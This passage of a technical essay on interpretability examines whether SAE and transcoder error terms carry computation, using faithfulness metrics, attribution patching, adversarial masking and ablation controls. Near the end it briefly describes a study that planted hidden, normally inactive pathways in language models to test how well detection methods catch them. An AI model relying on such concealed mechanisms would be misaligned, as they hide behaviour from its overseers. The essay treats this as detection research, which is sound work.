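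They applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and some have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. When the circuit could include error nodes, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behavior. Marks and colleagues point out that an error node isn't comparable to a single neuron or feature because it is a whole vector. They also ran the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which used a different attribution method on the same Pythia SAEs, found the same pattern.

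The ordering matches the added losses on ordinary text, and the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone. But the ordering comes from two fairly small models, and the faithfulness test covers only the later two thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the early layers because nodes there mostly respond to particular words, and their test sentences used different words from the sentences they used to find the circuits.

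A companion experiment shows why such results don't translate into shares of the computation. Marks and colleagues replaced the activations of a few nodes in the circuit with their averages and left the rest of the model alone. This eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term in place. The errors therefore could not do the task without those features, though the features also did it badly without the residual-stream errors. When a behavior needs two components, removing either can eliminate nearly all of it, so the two effects can add up to almost 200%. An ablation measures how much the behavior depends on the errors when everything else is intact, not the share of the computation they perform.

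The formula is also unstable when m(M) is close to m(∅). Suppose the full model can barely do the task on some prompt, with m(M) = 0.2 and m(∅) = 0.1. If the circuit scores 0.5, then F = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 4, or 400% of the model's performance. If m(M) is 0.05 instead, F is −8. Yet in both cases the circuit's score differs from the model's by less than half a logit.

How much this matters depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose we add a second prompt to the one with F = 4, with m(M) = 5, m(∅) = 0 and m(C) = 2.5, so that its F is 0.5. The average of the two F values is 2.25. Averaging each of the three scores over both prompts and then dividing, as in Marks and colleagues' definition, gives 0.57. A prompt with an extreme F affects this second result much less.

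*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report from a project at AI Safety Camp (a program for small research teams), shows the effect on real data. The team tested Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should prefer a plural verb like "go" to "goes". They computed faithfulness separately for each prompt and found many values far outside the range from 0 to 1. Most of these came from prompts on which the full model had a logit difference between −1 and 1. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model preferred the correct verb by more than 4 logits, the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526.

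The lower figure is more trustworthy, but it measures something slightly different because it covers only sentences on which the model is confident. The filtered scores formed two clusters, with the circuit working well on about half of the prompts and failing almost completely on the rest. The average of 0.526 therefore describes hardly any single prompt, although most readers would take it to mean that the circuit does about half of the job each time.

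### Single errors and groups of errors in Gemma

The AI Safety Camp team used the filtered prompts to ask what the residual-stream errors were doing. They began with an estimate called attribution patching, which replaces the experiment with a first-order approximation:

estimated effect = ∇ₑm · (e′ − e)

The gradient ∇ₑm gives the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the error, and e′ − e is the change that patching would make. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every node at once. The gradient is computed through the real model, where attention and normalization can change, so these estimates are better approximations than the edges of an attribution graph. Marks and colleagues checked the estimates on 30 prompts with Pythia. They were accurate for most features and errors, but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Averaging the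 gradient over ten points between the old and new values improved the estimates there.

In Gemma, the team patched residual-stream errors one at a time at the two positions where they mattered most, the word "that" and the verb inside the relative clause ("hate" in the example). The attribution estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true effects, so for single error terms, patching added little information beyond attribution.

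But faithfulness fell to 0.13 when the team changed many errors together, setting the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages at every layer except the final two. They suspected that the model builds up a representation of "plural subject" over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer detects it only when it is complete, which would leave the unfinished stages in the errors. To test this, they kept the errors at their averages but restored some later features to their values in the undisturbed run. Restoring a single plural-subject feature at layer 18 was not enough to recover faithfulness. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 brought it back to roughly 0.8, while restoring features at layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

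This is a good example of what interventions can establish. On these sentences, the errors before layer 18 matter mostly because later features depend on them, and the experiment identifies those features. It doesn't confirm the team's explanation, as they acknowledge. The errors could instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or removing them could have disturbed the MLP layers that compute the restored features (whether such damage is evidence about the errors' contents is a separate dispute). However, patching in errors from the paired prompt pushes the model towards the other verb, so the errors contain some information about the subject's number. This counts against disturbance as the full explanation.

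The team also averaged the errors in a sliding window of layers. Small windows before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Eight-layer windows did much more damage, and averaging the errors from layer 11 to layer 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. For comparison, the team averaged groups of features from the same layers. In the early and middle layers, averaging eight error nodes did more damage than averaging groups of features with a larger total attribution score. The team put little weight on this comparison because the measurements were noisy and those layers had few important features at the last word. Later components may also compensate for a removal, a known complication in all such experiments.

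### Why good estimates for single errors can fail for groups

Attribution predicts every single-node experiment well but the joint experiments badly. These results are compatible because patching one node at a time can't reveal how nodes interact. A window of eight errors has 28 pairs, and a first-order estimate leaves out the interaction within every pair.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An attention head chooses between the subject "girls" and the distractor "assistants". The subject's score is 6 higher, so it gets 99.8% of the head's attention after the softmax. Eight error terms each add 1 to this lead, and everything else together subtracts 2.

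- Removing one error reduces the lead to 5 and the attention on "girls" to 99.3%, a loss of 0.4 percentage points.
- Adding up eight such losses predicts a total of about 3.4 points.
- Removing all eight errors reduces the lead to −2 and the attention to 12%, a loss of 88 points.

If the errors had different sizes, removing a larger one alone would still have a larger effect, and attribution would rank them correctly. Its correlation with single-node patching would be nearly perfect, but its estimate for the whole group would still be far too low. There is no evidence that this exact case occurs in Gemma, but any step that saturates behaves similarly. Each removal uses up a little of the model's safety margin, and the damage appears when the margin is gone.

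Sums of attribution can also be too high. Suppose that one piece of information stays in the errors from layer 11 to layer 18. Patching any of the eight error nodes then changes everything downstream, so each is credited with the full effect, and the total is eight times the effect of changing them all. This makes the team's comparison with features harder to interpret, since the totals for errors and for features may count the same information a different number of times. Because a sum can be too high or too low, it isn't a reliable estimate of the joint effect. Some of the disagreement between the single-node and window tests may also come from the replacement values, since the single-node tests swapped in errors from the paired prompt and the window tests used averages.

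Replacing errors with their average keeps whatever they have in common across the task, such as the fact that the third word is always a noun, while replacing them with zero removes that too. The team therefore expected zero to do more harm. In the window experiments it did for errors, but the choice made little difference for features. They take this as rough evidence that the errors carry much information about the type of sentence and less about the particular sentence.

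The order was reversed in the restoration experiments, where restoring later features worked better when the team dropped the errors than when it averaged them. With the errors dropped, restoring 100 features at layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness to 1.0. This surprised the team, and they offer no explanation. The average error may itself be a misleading signal, because it mixes errors from singular and plural subjects. The restored features would then have to counteract that mixture, whereas a zero gives them nothing to counteract. If so, neither replacement is reliably less disruptive, and a study that reports only one of them may get a result that the other would overturn.

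### Dropping every error at once

The replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues is the extreme case because it drops all the errors of a cross-layer transcoder together. Attention and normalization can still change in response, so the model's output includes effects that the attribution graph omits. Its 50% agreement with the original model on the most likely next token is therefore an intervention result. Agreement rose with transcoder size and was higher for cross-layer than for per-layer transcoders, which fits the ordering by replacement score.

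The 50% agreement figure depends on the choice of prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. On such prompts, a small change in the logits can change the top token. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.40, a shift of 0.12 in their logit difference swaps them. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, swapping them takes a shift of almost 3.9. Agreement would presumably be higher than 50% on ordinary text, which has many predictable tokens.

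The figure can also miss damage, because a prompt still counts as a match if the probability of the correct token falls from 0.75 to 0.30 and no other token overtakes it. So the 50% measures how often dropping the errors changes the answer on moderately difficult prompts, but not how far the rest of the distribution moves. KL divergence measures that movement, so the GPT-2 experiment that trained transcoders further to reduce KL divergence is easier to interpret.

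KL divergence stops being informative when the damage is extreme. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used per-layer transcoders for Llama-2-7B-chat in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. On ten samples, omitting the error nodes raised the mean KL divergence from 0.0014 to 46.96. They conclude that error nodes are necessary for a faithful graph, which is true for these transcoders, but the KL divergence doesn't measure how much computation the error nodes carry.

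Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a model that had lost all information about the prompt and gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln(32,000) ≈ 10.4 nats from the original. The model without error nodes had a divergence of 47 nats, more than four times as much. If the original gives the next token a probability close to 1, this means that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ and strongly favors other tokens.

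Removing information can explain a KL divergence up to about the level of a uniform guess. Any divergence beyond that mostly reflects the size of the wrong logits. If a model is already confidently wrong, doubling all its logits would roughly double its KL divergence without changing the ranking of the tokens or losing any more computation. The standard deviation across the ten samples was 18.32 nats, which is larger than the range between a perfect copy and a uniform guess. The experiment shows that these transcoders can't replace the model's MLP layers without correction, but a KL divergence of 20 or 80 would have shown the same thing.

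## The case for searching for the most damaging removal

The two usual experiments, removing every error at once and removing them one at a time, test very few of the possible removals. With one error node per layer and position, a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B has 26 × 20 = 520 error nodes on a 20-token prompt. These have 2⁵²⁰ subsets, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵⁶, and the two experiments test 521 of them. On a strict view, the errors are unimportant only if the output stays the same whichever subset one removes, so the number to report is the damage from the worst removal.

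The 520 single removals can't predict the others when errors interact. Suppose there are only two errors, A and B, and we measure the change in a logit difference:

| How the errors act | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Either one is enough to add 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Both are needed to add 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| A adds 3 and B subtracts 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

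*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first three patterns ADDER, OR and AND gates. According to its analysis, when methods remove parts from an intact model, greedy searches find OR gates only partially and linear estimates miss them entirely. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a logical version of the last row. Three parts of their toy circuit compute x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which equals x₂. Removing one copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct.

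The usual experiments remove each error alone and then all of them together, which covers every possible removal when there are two errors but can miss every effect when there are four. Suppose A and B both indicate a plural subject, and either one is enough to add 4 to the logit difference, while C and D both indicate a singular subject, and either one is enough to subtract 4. Removing any one error changes nothing, and neither does removing all four, because the two contributions cancel. A researcher who ran only these experiments would report that the errors have no effect, even though removing A and B together lowers the logit difference by 4.

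### Searching subsets of attention heads

An early test of this kind, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), studied the attention heads in a GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Three heads, called Name Movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers noticed these backup heads only after knocking out the Name Movers.

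They therefore required a circuit C to behave like the full model M even after removals. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference and ∖K means "with K knocked out". Since they couldn't test every set, they tried ten random ones, each functional class of heads, and ten sets that a greedy search built up head by head to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

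### Letting an adversary choose the masks

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a model's weights instead of its activations, and they build a stronger search into the training of the decomposition.

1. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a leftover matrix Δ. Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of the output.
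2. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the output. A value of 0 means that one should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without any effect.
3. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere in [g, 1]. At g = 1 it has to be 1, at g = 0.3 it can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and at g = 0 it is completely free.
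4. An optimizer, called the adversary, adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to make the KL divergence between the masked model and the original as large as possible.
5. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to keep this divergence low, under random masks as well as adversarial ones. It also penalizes importance, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary.

The rule in step 3 is much stricter than a test that deletes all the unimportant parts together, which covers only r = 0. If two parts cancel, so that deleting both is harmless but deleting only one is not, both have to count as important.

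Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at a given position. They then started a fresh adversary on 128 sequences of 512 tokens and let it search for different lengths of time:

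| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over this model's 50,277 tokens would be at most 10.8 nats away from the original output. By 160 steps, the adversary had found masks that moved the output much further than that, while altering only what the decomposition had marked as wholly or partly dispensable. Random masks raised the model's cross-entropy loss only modestly, from 2.71 to 2.84 (with Δ left out), so they did not reveal this damage.

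The damage that any such search finds after a given number of steps is only a lower limit on the worst case, so failing to find a damaging mask may only mean that the search was too weak. In the table, stopping at 20 steps would have made the decomposition look fairly robust. Bushnaq and colleagues call their adversary relatively primitive and expect that better ones are possible.

### Six subcomponents or 150

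The same researchers used the adversary to check explanations of single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for a small set of subcomponents that was enough for this prediction, and found six. The six gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else deleted, and 0.969 with random masks on everything else. Four steps of adversarial search brought the probability below 0.0005.

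Including the adversary in the search for the set itself produced 150 subcomponents, with a probability of 0.443 under attack. The proposed explanation is that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Deleting everything else hides this because it removes those pathways too. The adversary can restore them without restoring whatever normally suppresses them.

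Even if a circuit only has to survive reasonable interventions, adversarial masks can be useful, because in another of their examples they better matched the effect of an ordinary intervention. The model has to close an angle bracket and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the original model lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same group from their graph for that prompt, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with all parts outside the graph deleted, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks. Only the adversarial result resembles the original model's behaviour. This is one prompt in a small model, but it suggests that adversarial masks reveal dependencies that plain deletion misses.

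### Random subsets as a cheaper check

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use random subsets for a more limited purpose, to check how large an effect their ranking of a model's nodes may have missed. They rank the nodes with a version of attribution patching that corrects for saturated attention, among other things. They then set aside the top nodes (1,024 in their plots) and draw random sets from the rest, including each node with probability p. For each set, they replace the values of all its nodes at once with those from a paired prompt and record the change in the output.

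A node's estimated effect is the average change for sets that contain it minus the average for sets that don't. Welch's t-test then checks whether the data rule out a true effect of at least θ. The smallest θ that it can rule out for every remaining node is an upper limit on the missed effects, at a confidence level such as 99%. Each run of the model patches many nodes at once, so this can take much less compute than patching every node separately, especially for averages over many prompts.

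The limit applies to the effects of single nodes, and it assumes that the effects in a set roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if pairs of nodes interact:

expected estimate for node n = I(n) + p · (sum of n's interactions with all other nodes)

Here I(n) is the effect of patching n alone. For the OR pair in the earlier table, I(A) is 0 and the interaction between A and B is −4. With p = 0.1, the estimate for A is −0.4, so the check detects the problem but understates it tenfold. If eight errors all carried the same information, a random set would contain all eight with probability 10⁻⁸, and the check would almost certainly find nothing.

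Random subsets can also limit how common large effects are among subsets. If 3,000 random subsets all change the output by less than some threshold, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of subsets drawn the same way would exceed it. That is useful for studying typical removals. But when p is one half, so that every subset of 520 errors is equally likely, 0.1% is still more than 10¹⁵³ subsets.

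### Applying the tests to error terms

In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, the leftover matrix Δ is close to an error term. For an input x, a weight matrix produces Wx and the subcomponents together produce Wx − Δx, so Δx is the true output minus the reconstruction, just as a transcoder's error is. They fix Δ's importance at zero and let the adversary mask it like any other unimportant part. Removing Δ while leaving every subcomponent at full strength raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. The adversarial results don't show how much of the damage involves Δ, because the adversary changes it together with thousands of subcomponents.

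For a transcoder or SAE, the analogous test would give every error node an importance of zero and replace each error e by m·e, with m anywhere between 0 and 1. (To use averages instead of zeros, one would move each error towards its average.) On the 20-token prompt, the adversary would adjust 520 values of m. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so 320 steps would take roughly as much compute as 1,000 forward passes, or about twice as much as removing each error once. The search should start from several random masks, because if it starts with every error intact, the gradient for an OR pair may be zero, since a small change to either error has no effect.

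The random-subset check is even simpler to carry over, since it only requires patching random sets of error nodes, but its assumption is doubtful here. Kramár and colleagues tested single neurons and the parts of attention heads, and warn that larger units such as whole layers may behave less linearly. An error node is a whole vector, and the gap between the single-error and window results in Gemma suggests that error terms interact.

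There seem to be no published results from either test on the error terms of SAEs or transcoders. Wagle and colleagues dropped all of the error terms, which is only one subset. The Gemma experiments used windows of eight consecutive layers, which can cover only 19 of the 1,562,275 ways to choose eight layers from a 26-layer model. Yan, Wei and colleagues, in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the most critical subsets of attention heads and neurons, but not error terms, using "soft" interventions to avoid trying every combination.

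### Removals that no input would produce

A worst-case mask may put the model into a state that no real input would cause, and the damage need not come from any real mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A model may store more circuits than it has neurons, in which case the idle circuits add a little noise to every computation. The noise is harmless as long as its positive and negative parts roughly cancel, but a worst-case mask can remove the negative parts and leave the positive ones.

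The same could happen with error terms. Suppose that each of the 520 errors moves a logit difference by 0.05, half of them up and half down, and that none has a systematic effect. Removing all of them changes nothing, but removing the 260 negative ones raises the logit difference by 13, which is enough to reverse most predictions. In this additive case, the worst removal adds up the sizes of the errors on one side, so, like attribution mass, it does not reliably distinguish noise from computation.

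Bushnaq and colleagues partly address this by making the adversary use the same r values for every sequence in a batch. Noise that is negative on one input will often be positive on another, so a shared mask has to exploit something more systematic. This makes the 40.2 nats harder to attribute to noise. But the adversary still had at least 38,912 numbers to tune against 65,536 token positions, so it could have overfit somewhat. Applying the finished mask to fresh text would show how much of the damage is systematic, and a test on error terms should include the same check.

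Another remedy is to limit the adversary to values that the model can produce. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays close to the model's whenever the parts outside it take values from a run on any input in a chosen continuous region. They check this with formal verification software, which can prove that no bad replacement exists in the region. Gradient ascent can't prove this, because it may miss a bad replacement that exists. Their experiments use vision models, and extending such proofs to a large language model would be much harder. The restriction also doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the replacement values come from one input and the circuit's own values from another, and perhaps no single input would produce both.

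A more practical difficulty arose with the GPT-2 circuit, where searching for the worst case failed to separate a better explanation from a worse one. The researchers compared the circuit with a deliberately naive version that left out several kinds of head, including the backups. Weaker tests, which used random sets and whole classes of heads, easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

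Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone might realistically want to perform, and on which inputs. This standard is sensible for editing a model, because the editor knows roughly which parts they will remove. It is harder to apply to error terms, because people remove them only to find out what they do.

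## Whether the damage from removing an error measures the computation in it

Removing an error term can worsen a model's predictions in two ways. It can take away information that later layers use, or it can give those layers an activation unlike any they received in training, so that they go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the error contained. Researchers who treat ablation as the deciding test for error terms assume that lost information accounts for most of the damage.

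Removing an error can do the same damage to the output whether or not it removes a computation. Suppose that removing an error lowers the logit of the correct verb by 2. In one model, the error held the subject's number, and a later attention head can no longer copy it, so a computation is lost. In another, the error was a mixture of leftovers, and removing it pushes a normally silent neuron over its threshold. That neuron then lowers the verb's logit by 2, although the model has lost no computation.

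Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a change pernicious if it activates hidden pathways like that silent neuron, and harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the output. They tested three common interventions, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from one another.

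Resampling the error can still produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the reconstruction as the horizontal coordinate and the error as the vertical one. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the reconstruction from (1, 0) with the error from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center.

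### Reconstructions against random vectors

Wes Gurnee raised the question in 2024 with an experiment on GPT-2 small, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later reran. Gurnee used SAEs for the residual stream at every layer and ran the model on 2 million tokens. The main comparison was between the SAE's reconstruction and a random vector at exactly the same distance from the true activation. Two further replacements separated the effect of length from that of direction:

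| What replaces the activation | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random vector, depending on the layer |
| Random vector at the same distance | the baseline |
| True activation, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | almost zero |
| Reconstruction, rescaled to the true activation's length | slightly higher than for the plain reconstruction |

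The damage comes from the direction of the error. SAE reconstructions also tend to be too short, but the third row shows that this does little harm. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and length accounted for more of the difference.

Gurnee also checked whether errors at neighboring positions were compounding. Replacing the activation at a single token left the ratio above 2 at that token and, in all but the last layer, at the next token. But the damage varied widely. When compared with 500 random vectors for each token, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more. Tokens whose reconstructions were especially damaging at one layer tended to show the same pattern at others, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

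This result counts against error size as a measure, whatever the explanation. The reconstruction and the random vector are the same distance from the activation at every token, so they have the same FVU, yet their effects on the output differ by a factor of up to 4.5.

It is much weaker evidence that the errors hold important information. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, and the model may ignore many of them (Gurnee listed this among the possible explanations). For a small change δ, KL divergence is roughly ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes the output's sensitivity to each direction. If the output responds equally to r of the d dimensions and not at all to the others, only r/d of a random vector's squared length affects the output, so an error of the same length lying wholly within those r dimensions does d/r times as much damage.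 A ratio of 4.5 would need r to be about 170, which doesn't seem absurd.

### A better-matched random vector

A fairer baseline should point in directions in which activations vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. They found that GPT-2 was much more sensitive to moving a real activation x towards an artificial activation y than to moving it in an evenly distributed random direction. They didn't test SAE errors. Moving x along y − x also subtracts some of x, which Lee and Heimersheim showed causes extra damage, so this baseline would make SAE errors look less damaging than they are.

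Their improved baseline works as follows:

1. Draw two activations, y₁ and y₂, either from the matched normal distribution or from real text unrelated to the prompt.
2. Take the difference y₁ − y₂, which doesn't contain x. The means cancel, and what remains lies mostly in directions in which activations vary a lot.
3. Scale the difference to the length of the SAE error and add it to x.

Drawing from real text or from the normal distribution made little difference. Both versions generally gave a KL divergence much closer to the SAE reconstruction's than Gurnee's baseline did. The two divergences were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate these replies when they summarize them as showing that the excess damage disappears.

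Even if dropping the error does exactly as much damage as adding y₁ − y₂, the error could still carry computation. Adding y₁ − y₂ leaves all of x in place, so the damage comes from disturbance. If the damage matches, a disturbance of that size is enough to explain the result, and the experiment gives no separate evidence of lost information. But losing a real feature could easily do as much damage as adding a false one. The baseline tests whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length, not whether they carry computation.

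Heimersheim and Mendel's other finding, that real activations seem to sit on plateaus, complicates both explanations. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial activations from the matched distribution had no plateau. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in the results about directions because of the baseline problem, but not in the plateaus.

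*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that activations assembled from SAE features also lack plateaus. A reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, so it may tolerate further changes less well than the activation it replaces, which would be a form of disturbance. Plateaus can also hide lost information, because the model may correct for one missing error but not for several together.

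### Linear and nonlinear parts of the error

Splitting the error and restoring one part at a time might show which part matters. Engels and colleagues did this with the linear map described earlier, which they report predicts about half of the error vector e and over 90% of its length. If B is the map, the linear part of the error is Bx and the nonlinear part is e − Bx.

The linear part of the error can be predictable and still contain information that the reconstruction lacks, because the map that predicts it takes the whole activation x as input, including whatever the SAE missed. If the dictionary lacks a feature with unit direction d and strength d·x, the error contains (d·x)d, which is a linear function of x even if the reconstruction has no trace of the feature.

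Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the features still missing from a dictionary are in the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma, larger SAEs at a fixed sparsity had a smaller linear part but roughly the same nonlinear part. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are fairly small, but they are consistent with the researchers' suspicion.

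The test on the model's output used SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the SAE error back to the reconstruction. Each part recovered a share of the increase in loss roughly proportional to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. So the nonlinear part does affect the computation in later layers.

Restoring part of an error doesn't show whether the damage came from losing information or from disturbing the activation, because it both returns whatever information that part held and moves the activation closer to its original value, x. Even if damage depended only on the distance from x, restoring either part would still help in proportion to its size.

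### When removing an error lowers the loss

Sometimes removing an error improves the model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using gradients to pick the layer that mattered most for each token's prediction. Replacing those activations with their reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by about 0.20 nats.

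To find out why, they split each error with the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct next token:

parallel part = (e·g / g·g) g

perpendicular part = e − parallel part

They then added each part back to the reconstruction.

| Activation passed to later layers | Cross-entropy | Change from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 | |
| Reconstruction + parallel part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
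| Reconstruction + perpendicular part | 4.108 | +0.330 |
| Reconstruction + both (the original activation) | about 3.98 | about +0.20 |

The two changes add up to 0.219, close to the 0.20 from restoring both parts together, so the parts interact little. Restoring only a fraction of either part gave intermediate results, and the signs stayed the same when the researchers used up to four gradient directions instead of one.

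Zeng and colleagues conclude that the SAE improves predictions by filtering out material unrelated to them, but "unrelated" is an odd description of something that changes the loss by 0.33 nats. The perpendicular part is constructed to have a dot product of zero with g, so a first-order estimate at the original activation gives it no effect on that token's prediction. Its measured effect was three times that of the parallel part, even though the estimate attributes everything to the parallel part. Gradient attribution therefore misses most of what the intervention finds here. The missed effect must come from curvature or from changes to the predictions for other tokens.

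The split also depends on the correct next token, which the model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. Zeng and colleagues still found an overall improvement, with a reduction of 0.206 nats, when they chose layers using the model's top guess. But the add-back test still uses the gradient for the correct answer, so knowledge of the answer may account for some of the 0.111-nat gain.

Removed material can be useful even if removing it lowers the loss. Replacing activations with reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.438 nats on tokens where the model's top guess was right, but raised it by 0.144 where the guess was wrong. The model seems to have become more confident in its guesses. The modified model's KL divergence from the original was also about 4.5 times that of an ordinary SAE on a single layer. The dropped errors may have moderated the model's confidence, which raises the loss on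 this text but is still part of how the model works.

The add-back test therefore sorts error components by whether they help predict the next token. Both lost information and disturbance can be in either group.

In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers froze the SAE's encoder, so that it detected the same features as before, and retrained only the decoder to bring the model's output closer to the original. KL divergence fell by 80%, and the improvement in loss vanished. Since the features were the same, most of the original divergence must have come from how the decoder wrote them back into the model rather than from information they lacked.

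### What retraining can recover

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead retrained the model. They inserted a frozen SAE into Gemma 2, so that the later layers received only its reconstruction, and trained low-rank adapters (small additions to the existing weights) in those layers. On held-out text, the adapters removed 30 to 55% of the loss that the SAE had added.

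That share of the damage did not depend on information found only in the error. At most the remaining 45 to 70% did, and the true figure is probably lower, because the adapters had not finished converging and larger ones did better.

The recovered share may not be pure disturbance, because retrained layers can also learn substitutes for what the error carried. Suppose an error carried the fact that the subject is plural, while the reconstruction kept the word "girls". The adapters could learn to infer the plural from the word, even though the original model used the error. Recovery therefore shows that the information was available elsewhere, but not that the original model got it there.

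Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the model fixed and briefly retrained SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. This closed 20 to 50% of the loss gap. Retraining an SAE can change which information it keeps, so both explanations could contribute to that figure. However, small adapters placed after the SAE's encoder achieved about 60% of the same gain with access only to the features already found. Adding the adapters after retraining brought little further improvement. Karvonen takes this as a sign of one common, easily corrected source of error, and I see no better explanation in the results.

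A low KL divergence after such training may not mean that the SAE's reconstruction resembles a natural activation. Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of SAEs trained on KL divergence throughout, and found that the output changed little until a distance of about 50, then changed very sharply (two real activations are about 82 apart on average). In an earlier write-up of that work (2024), Lee suggests that some of these SAEs reach a low divergence by using space outside the typical range of activations.

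Retraining matters most when researchers drop many errors together. With seven SAEs inserted at once in Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured a total cross-entropy of 7.83 nats, which adapters lowered to 2.78. The adapters also changed layers before the SAEs, so the model could have moved information into directions that the SAEs preserve. Even so, a researcher who took the original 7.83 as a measure of missing information would badly underestimate what the features can support.

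### Controls for a removal experiment

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that discarding results whose altered activations lie too far from natural ones is a poor control. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, so that they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked such a case above a legitimate one, where guessing gives 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, two distance measures from earlier work scored 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones.

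Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while forcing later neurons to stay within the ranges they show on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect vanished. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. They tested successful interventions, not the removal of error terms, but the test carries over naturally. If the damage from dropping an error vanishes once later neurons are kept in range, disturbance is the more likely explanation.

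A fair removal experiment would need several controls:

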